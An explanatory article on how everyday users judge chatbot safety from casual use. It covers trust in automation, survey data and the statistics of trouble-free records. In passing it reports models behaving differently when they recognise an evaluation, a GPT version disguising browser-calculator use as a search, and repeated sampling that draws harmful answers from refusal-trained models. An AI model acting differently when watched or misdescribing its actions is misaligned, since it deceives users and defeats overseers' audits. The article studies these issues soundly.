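# How everyday users form beliefs about an AI system's safety from casual interaction

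## What does it mean to believe that a chatbot is safe?

People who use chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini form views about how safe these systems are, mostly through conversation. They go by how good the answers sound, what the system declines to do and which mistakes they happen to catch. Psychologists and engineers have studied this sort of judgement for decades as "trust in automation", at first with autopilots and factory controllers. Most of the experiments measure whether people trust a system to be right. That is different from whether people think it is safe, because a system that is nearly always right could still help someone commit a poisoning.

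Marta, a hypothetical user, manages rental flats. For eight months she has used the same chatbot to write to tenants, understand insurance clauses and help her son with chemistry. Once, after reading a news story about a poisoning, she asked it how to make a nerve agent, and it declined. Another time it gave the wrong weekday for a date, and she laughed and corrected it from her wall calendar. When a friend asks what she thinks of the chatbot, she says it's safe.

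### What Marta might mean

She might mean that the chatbot is harmless in ordinary use, so it won't give her son dangerous advice or invent a clause that loses her a dispute with a tenant. She might mean that it is hard to misuse, so it would give little help to a person who wanted to hurt someone. Or she might mean that it behaves well when nobody is watching, for instance when it works as an agent (a system that acts on a user's behalf with little supervision) and sorts her mailbox overnight. Safety in the full sense means a low chance of serious harm in all of these situations.

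Engineers make similar distinctions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), groups the causes of harm by who, if anyone, intends it. Nobody intends harm in a mistake, while the user does in misuse. In misalignment, the AI system itself is the adversary and knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, though the paper uses "knowingly" in a very broad sense. The fourth group, structural risks, arises from interactions between many people, organisations and systems, and no single conversation could reveal these risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, also separates malicious use from malfunctions, and it distinguishes two kinds of malfunction, unreliable answers and loss of control.

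Shah and colleagues expect mistakes to cause severe harm, meaning harm on the scale of humanity, much less often than misuse or misalignment. They reason that testing and other standard safety engineering work well where there is no adversary. If they are right, Marta's eight months have taught her most about mistakes, the least likely of the three to cause severe harm. Mistakes may still be what matters for her own household.

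A model can do well on one measure and poorly on another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model was about as harmless in everyday use as its predecessor and rarely declined harmless or answerable requests. But when Anthropic tested it as an agent, without the extra safeguards the company adds in its products, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of all the models in the comparison. A person chatting with it about leases would notice that it was helpful but would not see how it handled malicious requests as an agent.

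Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had raised its estimate of catastrophic risk due to misalignment from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The company said it was less certain after incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. Users could not have learned about this change from an ordinary chat.

Even professionals find it hard to establish how a model behaves when unobserved, because it may behave differently when a situation looks like a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, readings of the model's internal state linked its recognition that it was being tested to a specific choice it made. The figure for Claude Opus 5 was 32%. cheema objects that Anthropic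 gives little or no estimate of how much that recognition changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The 43% therefore does not show that the model acts worse when unobserved, but it does mean that good conduct in an audit leaves that question partly open. Marta has much less evidence than the auditors.

### Where refusals come from

Developers build a chatbot in stages. In pre-training, they feed a huge amount of text to a program, called the model, and adjust its internal settings until it can continue a passage plausibly. In post-training, they reward outputs that people prefer and penalise the rest. Then they put the model inside a larger system with a chat window, web access and, often, filters that block harmful questions or answers. GPT-5, for example, is a model, and ChatGPT is a system built around several models.

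A refusal is a reply that declines a request, either because a policy forbids it or because the system lacks the knowledge. Policy refusals come largely from post-training. For years OpenAI trained its models either to comply in full or to refuse outright. According to Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, this works well against openly malicious requests but is brittle when the wording obscures the user's intent. In an example from OpenAI's web summary, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a user asks for exact electrical specifications for setting off fireworks and shows no sign of bad intent. The older model, o3, supplied them, while GPT-5 withheld them and pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data. GPT-5's training had penalised outputs that broke the safety policy, more heavily for worse breaches, and rewarded the other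 outputs for helpfulness. In another method, deliberative alignment, OpenAI trains a model on the text of its safety rules so that it refers to them in its written reasoning before it answers.

So Marta saw a learned response to one bluntly worded request. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can still sometimes get harmful material by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

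The response may not even have come from the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on the same model. Fable, for the general public, has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is available to organisations that have passed a check. In an earlier version, described in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards redirected questions on some topics to a different, weaker model. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and some of the questions were harmless. Marta might reasonably not care which component stopped her until she uses the same model in another company's product, with different safeguards or none.

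### Trust, and whether the system deserves it

Several words in this field sound interchangeable and are not.

| Term | Meaning | In Marta's case |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | A low chance that a system causes serious harm, in ordinary use, under attempted misuse or when it acts unobserved | What she vouches for to her friend |
| Robustness | How well safe behaviour holds up under unusual, hostile or high-stakes conditions | Whether the refusal would survive a cleverer request |
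| Accuracy | How often the system's answers are correct | The wrong weekday counts against it |
| Actual trustworthiness | How far a system deserves trust for a given purpose, whatever anyone thinks of it | She cannot see this directly |
| Perceived trustworthiness | How far a user judges that the system deserves trust | High |
| Trust | Willingness to depend on a system when being wrong would cost something | She would let it interpret a lease |
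| Reliance | Acting on the output, which an onlooker can observe | She sends its letter without rereading it |
| Calibration | The match between a user's trust and what the system deserves | Nobody has checked |

The standard account of how trust relates to reliance comes from Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004), which later work on AI still builds on. They treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is behaviour, and it also depends on workload, time pressure, self-confidence and the effort of switching a system on. Marta may send the letter because the post goes at five, so her sending it is weak evidence of her trust. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) applies the same distinction to automated investment advice, treating what people say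 about an adviser and what they do with their money as different measurements.

Lee and See give examples of both over-trust and under-trust. When the automated navigation of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Similar mistakes can happen on a smaller scale with a chatbot. Marta would be over-trusting it if she sent a tenant a notice with a legal deadline that it had made up. A plausible but false statement by a language model is usually called a hallucination. Her colleague, who heard about the weekday, would be under-trusting the chatbot by not letting it check her spelling, which it does well. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's advice instead of checking for oneself,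 and complacency is checking less because the system has seemed reliable so far.

Besides the right overall level of trust, Lee and See ask for resolution, meaning that trust should rise and fall noticeably as a system's capability does, and specificity, meaning that it should attach to particular functions and particular moments. "It's safe" has almost no specificity, since it covers letters, lease law, nerve agents and the overnight mailbox all at once. This is a bigger problem with chatbots than with most machines, because chatbots do very well on hard tests and fail at some basic tasks, a pattern the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls "jagged". A chatbot's mistake about a weekday is therefore weak evidence about whether it will handle a question on drug doses well or badly.

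Lee and See also write that trust can rest on performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) or purpose (why someone built it). People readily infer one from another. Marta has seen only the chatbot's performance, so when she takes its refusal as a sign that it, or the company behind it, means well, she is inferring purpose from performance. Conversation seems to make this inference easy. *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI*, an In-Mind psychology article for general readers, describes how people build a "theory of machine" by questioning and listening, just as they do to work out other people's minds. This theory is a set of beliefs about what a system can do and how it will behave, and a few natural-sounding replies may be enough to start one.

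Questionnaires can blur these distinctions. A widely used scale of trust in automation asks people whether the system has integrity, whether they can trust it and whether they are familiar with it. These items measure perceived trustworthiness, trust and familiarity, so a single score is hard to interpret as a measure of any one of them, and harder still as a measure of belief about safety. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025) make this criticism in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, which aims to explain how a system's actual characteristics lead to a person's opinion of it.

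### The Trustworthiness Assessment Model

Schlicker and colleagues' answer, the Trustworthiness Assessment Model, is a theory, not an experiment. It draws on research on how people judge one another. For example, an observer cannot see a stranger's extraversion directly, but infers it from signs such as colourful clothes and a lot of talking. They propose that people judge machines in the same way.

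The model compares the system's characteristics, meaning everything that anyone could in principle know about it, with the user's own list of requirements. Actual trustworthiness is the degree to which the characteristics meet those requirements for a given task at a given time. It therefore depends on who the user is, but not on what the user believes about the system. Suppose two people both require a skin-cancer detector to be right 90% of the time, and the detector is right 95% of the time on light skin and 80% on dark skin. It is trustworthy for the light-skinned user but not for the dark-skinned one. Users' requirements can also differ. Marta's list for "safe" may have a single item, about her family, while a public-health official's list would start with misuse.

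A user can't observe a system's actual trustworthiness directly, so she relies on cues. A cue is anything she can notice and treat as evidence, such as a particular answer, the speed of the reply, the look of the interface, a logo, a certificate or a colleague's opinion. She uses the cues to fill in her list, marking each line with a tick, a cross or a blank for "don't know". The completed list is the system's perceived trustworthiness. She trusts the system once the ticks pass her personal threshold, which is lower for people with a trusting disposition. Acting on that trust has a separate threshold that depends on the stakes, so someone may trust a chatbot and still take a lease dispute to a solicitor.

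The accuracy of the list depends on four conditions. The system must give cues that are relevant and available, and the user must detect those cues and use them correctly. If any of these conditions fails, the list can be wrong.

Relevance is how strongly a cue is connected to the quality the user wants to judge. Eight months of decent letters are relevant to ordinary use but hardly at all to misuse. The refusal does concern misuse, but it is weak evidence of robustness because refusal training handles openly malicious requests best. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 99% of robust chatbots and 95% of fragile ones would turn down Marta's question. If she began with even odds that hers was robust, the refusal should move her from 50% to about 51%. Nothing she has seen is relevant to how the system acts unobserved.

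More informative cues exist, but users can't see them in a chat window. For misuse, they would come from red-teaming, the deliberate and systematic testing of a system for harmful failures. For unobserved conduct, they would come from audits like the one Cheema discusses. Some of this information is public, in long documents, but companies keep much else about how they train, safeguard and evaluate their leading models private.

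Users can also miss a cue that is in plain view. Marta caught the wrong weekday because the calendar hung in front of her. She would probably have missed an equally silly error in the insurance clause, which she had asked about because she couldn't follow it. Schlicker and colleagues cite evidence that people are better at recognising a system's failures when they can do the task well themselves. If so, Marta is best at detecting errors in the tasks where she least needs the chatbot, and her count of one error in eight months includes only errors she was able to recognise. Sycophancy, the tendency of some systems to agree with users or flatter them even when the users are wrong, would make detection harder still, because an error that repeats her own assumption would look correct to her.

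Utilisation is the weight Marta gives to the cues she has noticed. According to studies that Schlicker and colleagues cite, lay people rely more on a small sample of personal experience than on information from large-scale testing. Marta may do this too, but her bigger mistake is to treat cues about one sort of safety as evidence of every sort. Because the letters went well, she concludes that the chatbot is safe, and therefore that it would not help a poisoner. The cues were real and she saw them correctly, but they don't support that conclusion.

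When Marta tells her friend that the chatbot is safe, her remark becomes what Schlicker and colleagues call a secondary cue, which is evidence that comes from another person's assessment rather than from the system. Her assessment is based on her own requirements, and the friend, who may run a pharmacy, may have quite different ones. Neither is likely to notice the difference, because both use the word "safe". Researchers have begun to apply the model to chatbots. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025) uses it to compare how students and staff see their university's chatbot and ChatGPT, and extends it from trust to perceived privacy and perceived hallucinations.

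### When the signals and the system part ways

Schlicker and colleagues focus mostly on the person judging the system. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) starts with the designers who choose the cues. Liao and Sundar argue that a model's trustworthiness is distinct from how it is communicated. Designers make separate decisions about each, so one can change without the other. A company could quickly give a poor model a calm tone and an attractive interface, or greatly improve a model without giving users any way to tell.

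People may judge a chatbot by its surface features. Liao and Sundar cite a survey from the early 2000s that asked 2,500 people how they judged the credibility of websites, and the cue people mentioned most often was how the site looked. People who lack the time, knowledge or motivation to examine content rely on rules of thumb, and Liao and Sundar expect them to do the same with AI. Some of these rules are sound, but others have little basis, such as the assumption that a system that explains itself must be competent.

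Liao and Sundar call a cue "warranted" when the designers use it truthfully, it reflects a real quality of the model, and it leads the intended users to a well-calibrated judgement. They also recommend "expensive" cues to guard against deception. The idea comes from biology, where a signal is believable if a weaker animal could not produce it. Certification by an established review board and a long record of clean audits are both expensive in this sense. The refusal Marta received is much less so, because a crude filter that looks for the words "nerve agent" could have produced it with almost no effort. OpenAI itself points out that a model can be safe by refusing everything. The refusal may well have been the sincere work of a careful deployer (the organisation that offers the system to users), but a careless deployer could have produced the same one.

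None of this makes Marta foolish. Schlicker and colleagues distinguish an accurate assessment, which matches the system, from a justified one, in which the person has made proper use of the cues they received. Marta's confidence about everyday letters is fairly well justified and may be accurate. Her confidence that the chatbot would refuse to help a determined poisoner could also be accurate, but only by luck. She has no cues about how it behaves unobserved, so no belief she formed about that would be justified. More careful thought would show her this, but to form a justified belief she would need evidence that her conversations do not contain.

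## How safe do people say chatbots are?

Pollsters mostly ask about things other than whether chatbots are safe. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, conducted from 17 to 23 February 2026. In it, 49% said they use a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, compared with 33% in August 2024. The real growth may be larger, because the 2024 question was easier to say yes to: it asked whether people had *ever* used one. In the 2026 survey, only 16% expected AI to have a positive impact on society over the next 20 years, while 40% expected a negative one.

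None of the published questions was about whether chatbots are safe. The closest ones were about the companies that build AI and about personal information, which 71% of respondents expect AI to make less secure.

Even the 16% depends heavily on which answers people could choose. Pew offered "equally positive and negative", which 31% chose. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 US adult citizens a similar question between 31 March and 2 April, but left out the 20-year horizon and made the middle option "neither positive nor negative". Only 17% chose that option, and 31% expected positive effects, nearly twice Pew's figure. More people still expected negative effects, at 46%.

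### Trust in "AI" and trust in a chatbot

Surveys from outside the United States can seem contradictory, with majorities wary of AI but willing to trust chatbots. In the UK, 75% of adults told YouGov in December 2025 that they were concerned AI could pose a threat to humanity. Yet most people in a UK survey by Enock and Margetts trusted language models for information about their health, according to the Oxford Internet Institute report *Large Language Models in the UK*. The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, which covers over 48,000 people in 47 countries, surveyed from November 2024, reports that more than half of people are unwilling to trust AI. But in one of several rounds of a 2025 international survey by the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, a majority of the roughly 1,000 participants trusted their chatbot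 to act in their best interests, according to Project Liberty's newsletter *Who do you trust more* (2025).

Much of the contradiction goes away once the questions stand side by side.

| What the question was about | Answer | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on society over 20 years | 16% positive, 40% negative | Gottfried and colleagues, US |
| US companies developing and using AI responsibly | 59% have little or no confidence | Gottfried and colleagues, US |
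| AI making decisions or taking actions | 18% trust it | YouGov, UK |
| AI making ethical decisions | 23% trust it a great deal or a fair amount | YouGov, US |
| AI providing accurate information | 47% trust it a great deal or a fair amount | YouGov, US |
| Own chatbot acting in one's best interests | 58% trust it | Project Liberty, international |
| Language models giving health information | 67% trust them | Enock and Margetts, UK |

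The samples differ, so small gaps between rows mean little. The two US rows from YouGov are the most reliable comparison because the same people answered both, and twice as many trusted AI to provide information as to make ethical decisions. People seem fairly willing to take information from a chatbot and much less willing to let it decide or act. In the UK survey, 72% would not trust AI to act on their behalf without approval. Of all the questions in these polls, that one comes closest to measuring trust in how a system behaves when nobody is watching.

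Two sources report the 58% figure differently. Project Liberty compares it with the 28% who trust elected officials to act in their best interests. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* gives 58% as the share who trust chatbots *more than* their elected representatives. These are different claims, since a person can trust both, or neither, and still trust one more. Under either reading, the question is about goodwill and doesn't cover whether the chatbot would help someone carry out a poisoning.

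### Which harms people have in mind

A much smaller survey comes closer to measuring beliefs about safety. *Safety Perceptions of Generative AI Conversational Agents* (Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 123 people in the US in December 2024 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Respondents read descriptions of 13 kinds of bad output and rated how likely a chatbot was to produce each, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). The researchers dropped one item that did not fit and grouped the other 12 into three sets using factor analysis, which finds questions that people tend to answer alike. Respondents generally thought a chatbot was unlikely to produce offensive language (median 1.5) or discrimination, such as stereotypes and exclusionary language (median 2). They were undecided about misinformation and unhelpful answers, which formed a single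 set (median 3).

Threatening output, including encouragement of self-harm, fell into the same set as swearing. Wrong information about medicine or law that causes real-world harm fell into the same set as answers that are less helpful in some dialects. Respondents may have been sorting outputs by what they look like, with little regard to how much harm they do. Tolsdorf and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, and a sample of 123 could not establish it. If it is right, many users consider rude replies unsafe as well as dangerous ones.

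Tolsdorf and colleagues left malicious use off the list because they wanted risks that a user can observe directly in a chatbot's output. Their study therefore measures only beliefs about safety in ordinary use. They measured trust with separate questions, and the average answers were close to the midpoint of the scale. Trust was most closely related to whether people expected a chatbot to get things right. People who expected more misinformation had clearly less trust in a chatbot's reliability (a correlation of −0.63, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship), while the link was much weaker for offensive language (−0.29).

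People who write about chatbots without being asked by a researcher also complain mostly about errors. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) collected 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments written between November 2022 and June 2025. The posts were about ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek, Llama, Mistral and Qwen. A language model sorted the reported risks into seven categories from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and its choices matched the researchers' for 87% of a 200-entry test sample.

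Problems of validity and reliability, such as invented facts, inconsistent performance and misunderstood requests, made up 58.4% of the reports. Accountability and transparency made up about 16%, security and resilience 9.3%, the category called "Safe" 6.4%, fairness 4.5%, privacy 3.9% and explainability 1.2%.

The "Safe" reports include problems that a specialist in catastrophic risk would not expect. One user grieved because an update had changed a chatbot's personality. Another had noticed that ChatGPT helped people justify bad behaviour and blame everyone else. A third was advised to switch off a security protection across an entire website, with no warning about the consequences. The researchers also included a remark that Mistral was "very uncensored", although the user seems to have meant it as praise. The percentages therefore reflect what the researchers counted as a risk, which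 sometimes differs from what worried the user. Complaints about Claude leaned towards security and resilience, but largely because of unstable service rather than attacks.

Li and colleagues note that technical research gives far more attention to fairness, explainability and privacy than these users did. Developers' own safety tests differ even more from what these users focused on, since a Reddit user has almost no opportunity to see how a model acting as an agent handles malicious requests, or whether it recognises a test. Jailbreaks, in which a user words a request to get around a model's safeguards, are one of the few things that both developers and users pay attention to.

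The 6.4% is a poor measure of how much the public thinks safety matters, because people post about what they notice. A user can discover an invented citation by looking it up, but if a chatbot helped a stranger plan a poisoning, no other user would see it. Reddit's users are also unlikely to be typical, and many of the posts came from forums for AI enthusiasts.

### Distrusting the company and trusting the chatbot

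The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that, in three rounds of its survey, people trusted AI chatbots to act in their best interests but did not trust AI companies "to do what is right". The two questions are worded differently, so the gap is hard to measure exactly. These totals could also come from two separate groups, one that trusts chatbots and another that distrusts companies.

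If 49% of US adults use chatbots and 71% expect AI to make personal information less secure, at least 20% must do both, because the two figures add up to 120%. In YouGov's US survey, 46% expected AI to harm society and 28% expected it to harm their own lives, so at least 18% expected harm to society but did not expect it to harm their own lives.

Most of this is reasonable. A worry about society may have little to do with the chatbot's behaviour. In the same survey, 64% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and a person can believe that and still think a chatbot explains insurance clauses well. People also have different evidence for each judgement. Marta has used her chatbot for eight months but knows about the company's board only from the news. In Lee and See's terms, her trust is based on performance, while her doubts about the company concern purpose.

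People's control over whether to follow an AI's advice probably matters as well. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 for *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* and found that 60% were uncomfortable with AI being used for tasks like diagnosis and treatment. Yet 20% of US adults, or 42% of chatbot users, told Gottfried and colleagues that they ask chatbots for medical advice. These could be entirely different people, but the same person could also reasonably give both answers, because she can ignore a chatbot's advice at home more easily than a decision made at the hospital.

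Some people also use chatbots they don't trust. Tolsdorf and colleagues cite earlier research in which people gave language models sensitive health information despite privacy worries, because it was convenient. Li and colleagues found a Gemini user on Reddit who complained that opting out of the use of conversations for training meant losing the chat history. Anyone who stays on those terms has accepted a trade-off, but their continued use is poor evidence that they are happy with it.

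The surveys suggest that many people doubt a company's motives but still trust its chatbot to act in their best interests. This is harder to defend than trusting the chatbot to be accurate, since people can check some of its answers. The company trains the model, chooses its safeguards and can change both overnight, so doubts about its motives ought to carry over to the chatbot.

### Does use raise trust, or do trusting people use chatbots more?

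Tolsdorf and colleagues also used latent class analysis to group their 123 respondents by similar patterns of answers. They named the groups Hesitant Skeptics, Cautious Trusters and Confident Adopters.

| | Hesitant Skeptics | Cautious Trusters | Confident Adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 37 | 42 | 44 |
| Expected misinformation and unhelpful answers (mean, 1–5) | 3.80 | 2.76 | 2.16 |
| Expected discrimination | 3.15 | 2.06 | 1.43 |
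| Expected offensive language | 2.29 | 1.89 | 1.00 |
| Trust in reliability | 2.24 | 3.23 | 3.19 |
| Use chatbots more than once a week | 41% | 62% | 75% |

The Trusters and the Adopters had about equal trust in chatbots' reliability, but the Trusters expected more harmful output. A questionnaire about trust alone would not have shown this difference.

The groups differed more clearly in frequency of use than in most other traits. After adjusting for age, income and other characteristics, frequent users had about three times the odds of being Confident Adopters and about a quarter of the odds of being Hesitant Skeptics, compared with infrequent users. Still, 41% of the Skeptics were frequent users. Respondents who were not heterosexual were also much more likely to be Skeptics, and respondents with higher incomes were more likely to be Adopters.

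The 41% is only 15 people and the 75% only 33, and the margin of error for a group of 37 is roughly 15 percentage points either way. The survey could reliably detect only very large effects, with odds nearly three times as high or about a third as high. One statistical criterion favoured five groups, but the researchers chose three, partly because they were easier to interpret. The sample also used chatbots heavily. About 60% used them more than once a week in late 2024. More than a year later, only about 34% of US adults told Gottfried and colleagues that they used them several times a week or more. The link between use and confidence is plausible, but its size is very uncertain.

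The link between use and confidence also doesn't show that use causes confidence. If 40 of 50 trusting people take up chatbots but only 15 of 50 wary people do, then 73% of users are trusting, against 22% of non-users, even though nobody has changed their mind. Bad experiences can strengthen the pattern, because people who catch a serious mistake and give up are no longer frequent users, and those who remain are more trusting on average.

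There is direct evidence of some of this selection. Among people who don't use chatbots, 45% told Gottfried and colleagues that distrust of the information's accuracy was a major reason, and another 30% called it a minor one. Lack of interest was a more common answer, and people don't always judge their own reasons well, but distrust does seem to keep many people away.

The evidence that use raises trust is weaker. Between 2024 and 2026, chatbot use in the US grew a lot, but the share of adults with little or no confidence in AI companies stayed at 59%. Adults under 30, who use AI more than most, were more likely than older adults to expect harm from it. Both findings are evidence against the idea that using chatbots makes people view AI more favorably in general. They don't show whether it makes people trust their own chatbot, the kind of trust Marta passed on to her friend.

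To find out whether using a chatbot changes how much people trust it, researchers would have to measure people's trust before they start and again some months later, and compare them with people who never started. Pew's standing panel of respondents could in principle be used for this, but Pew compares overall totals for 2024 and 2026, not each person's answers over time. Even a panel study has a weakness, because people who start using a chatbot may already have been growing more favorable toward the technology.

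Random assignment would deal with that. Researchers could offer free access and encouragement to a random half of a group of non-users, then compare the two halves, including people who never took up the offer. Recruitment would be difficult, since 67% of non-users told Pew they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next 12 months. It might be easier to pay a random half of a group of regular users to stop for a month and see whether their trust falls. Either study would need separate questions about accuracy, misuse and unsupervised behaviour.

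## What can months of trouble-free use show?

A long run without trouble could be a good reason to trust a chatbot more, whether or not using one actually makes people do so. How good a reason it is depends on the length of the run and which failures are at issue. Suppose Marta has had 300 conversations in her eight months and none went badly, leaving aside the wrong weekday for now.

### The rule of three

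Suppose also that the chatbot fails in a fixed share p of conversations, and that each conversation is independent of the others. One conversation then goes well with probability 1 − p, and n in a row go well with probability (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians rule out any failure rate that would make such a clean run less than 5% likely. The highest rate that survives is the one at which

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

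Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Marta's 300 conversations without a failure put the upper limit on the chatbot's failure rate at 3/300, or 1%. If it failed in one of every 100 conversations on average, about one user in 20 would still see no failures in 300. The true rate could be far lower than 1%, but her record doesn't show that it is.

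The rule is routine in medicine. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, regulators expect companies to use it when a side effect never turns up in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to weighing medical evidence, adds that anyone reading a report of zero cases should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they followed and for how long. Marta can say how much she has used the AI system, but little about how thoroughly she looked for problems.

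### Two chatbots with the same clean record

Two imaginary chatbots can illustrate whether the 300 clean conversations behind the 1% ceiling are enough to distinguish a very good system from a much worse one. System A fails once in 100,000 conversations and system B once in 1,000.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that 300 conversations all go well | 99.7% | 74.1% |
| Users in 1,000 who see at least one failure in 300 conversations | 3 | 259 |
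| Failures a day at ten million conversations a day | 100 | 10,000 |

Marta's record is about 1.35 times (0.997/0.741) as likely if she has A as if she has B. This number, called the likelihood ratio, is the factor by which her odds should change. If she began at even odds, she should now be about 57% confident that she has A, the better system, even though B fails a hundred times as often. To reach 95%, she would need nearly 3,000 trouble-free conversations, which would take more than six years at her pace.

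About 740 of every 1,000 people who have used B as much as she has could honestly tell a friend that nothing had ever gone wrong. Pooling their experience would help, because ten friends with 300 trouble-free conversations each have as much evidence as one person with 3,000, provided they compare what happened and don't just agree that B is safe.

Even System A produces 100 failures a day, so it is not harmless. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the same multiplication, failure rate times number of queries, and notes that models with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold or more in expected failures. The total also depends on what counts as a failure, which might be only harmful answers or might also include gibberish.

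### Why 300 conversations count for less than 300

The calculation so far overstates what Marta's experience can show, because it treats her 300 conversations as independent draws from everything people ask a chatbot, when most of them were letters to tenants. If they fall into 30 kinds of request, and the kind alone decides whether the chatbot fails, she has only 30 independent observations, and her ceiling on failures rises from 1% of conversations to 10% of the kinds of request. She also tends to word her requests in similar ways, which narrows the sample further. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found that even innocent rewording of a query could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

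Her only evidence about misuse is that the chatbot refused one question about a nerve agent. The approximation 3/n is inaccurate for a single observation, but the exact formula, 1 − p = 0.05, gives p = 95%, so one refusal is compatible with a chatbot that would comply 95% of the time.

That is an extreme bound, and most chatbots are surely far better. But models choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a question once may answer it the next time. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests, with no tricks in the wording, to five small models trained to refuse such requests. They first collected one answer to each request, with the model always choosing the most likely next word. Then they collected 10,000 answers to each request using the usual random word choice. An automated judge decided which answers were harmful.

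| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one, 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With so many tries, even rare mistakes by the judge matter. If it wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000, it would mark about 63% of the requests even for a perfect model. The low total for Olmo suggests that the judge errs much less often, at least on Olmo's answers. The tested models are also far weaker than the ones behind the leading chatbots. Still, the experiment shows that one answer reveals little, because four of the five models looked nearly alike on the first try but turned out to be very different.

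Marta's record may span several versions of the system. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) studied ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. In those eight months, OpenAI released four versions of the reasoning model they tracked. If Marta's 300 conversations had been split evenly across the four, she would have had 75 with each, and the ceiling for the current one would be 4%. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour they measured became at least 1.5 times more or less common. Some of Marta's record with older versions still applies to the current one, but she can't know how much.

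Users never notice some failures. One of the 20 was "calculator hacking", in which the model used a web browser as a calculator while presenting this to the user as a search. It happened in about 35 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies. A user who got the right sum would have had no reason to suspect anything. Users can also miss a failure in legal or technical work even after something has gone wrong, as Breakthrough Journal's *When the Machine Is Usually Right* points out.

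If Marta notices only a share d of the failures, the ceiling on the true rate becomes 3/(n × d). Someone who would catch one failure in ten can rule out only rates above 10% after 300 conversations without noticing a failure.

### What the record is good for

Most of these objections matter much less when the question is whether Marta's next letter will be all right. Her past letters are the right sample for that question, because the next one will be a similar request in her usual wording. She reads the letters before sending them and is a decent judge of tone and spelling, so d is high. A 1% chance of a clumsy letter is also a risk she can easily accept.

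OpenAI's research supports this kind of inference, because what people asked last month was a fairly good guide to what they would ask next. In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues took past conversations, replaced the old model's last reply with one from a new model, and used the rate of misbehaviour in the new replies to predict the rate after release. Half of the predictions were within a factor of about 1.5. Some were much further off, and calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 was 21 times as common as predicted. But these larger errors came mainly from differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how web tools behaved. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

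Months of trouble-free use give a user reason to keep using a chatbot in the same way, but not to move from letters to eviction notices, or from reading every draft to letting the chatbot answer her mail overnight.

### Credence goods

Economists call a product a credence good if buyers can't judge its quality even after using it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added this category to goods that buyers can inspect beforehand, like furniture, and goods they can judge after trying them, like a restaurant. Their example is the removal of an appendix. Whether the operation was worthwhile depends on whether the appendix was diseased, but the patient recovers either way and can't tell without paying for further information.

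A chatbot is all three. *AI as a Credence Good* (2026), a theoretical paper on competition between AI companies, notes that users can usually see the price, speed and interface quality, but often can't fully observe reliability or the later cost of errors, even after use. Marta can judge a letter by reading it. She finds out whether the chatbot read a lease correctly only if a tenant disputes it. She won't learn whether it would help a stranger make a poison, however long she uses it.

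Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, tested how people use AI systems when they can't see how good each one is. Participants did three kinds of task over ten rounds, and in each round they could hand the decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Without information about quality, they used the systems too little when few were poor and too much when many were, and they learned only slightly from round to round. When each system came with an accuracy score, they avoided most of the poor ones, though the benefit was smaller when poor systems were common.

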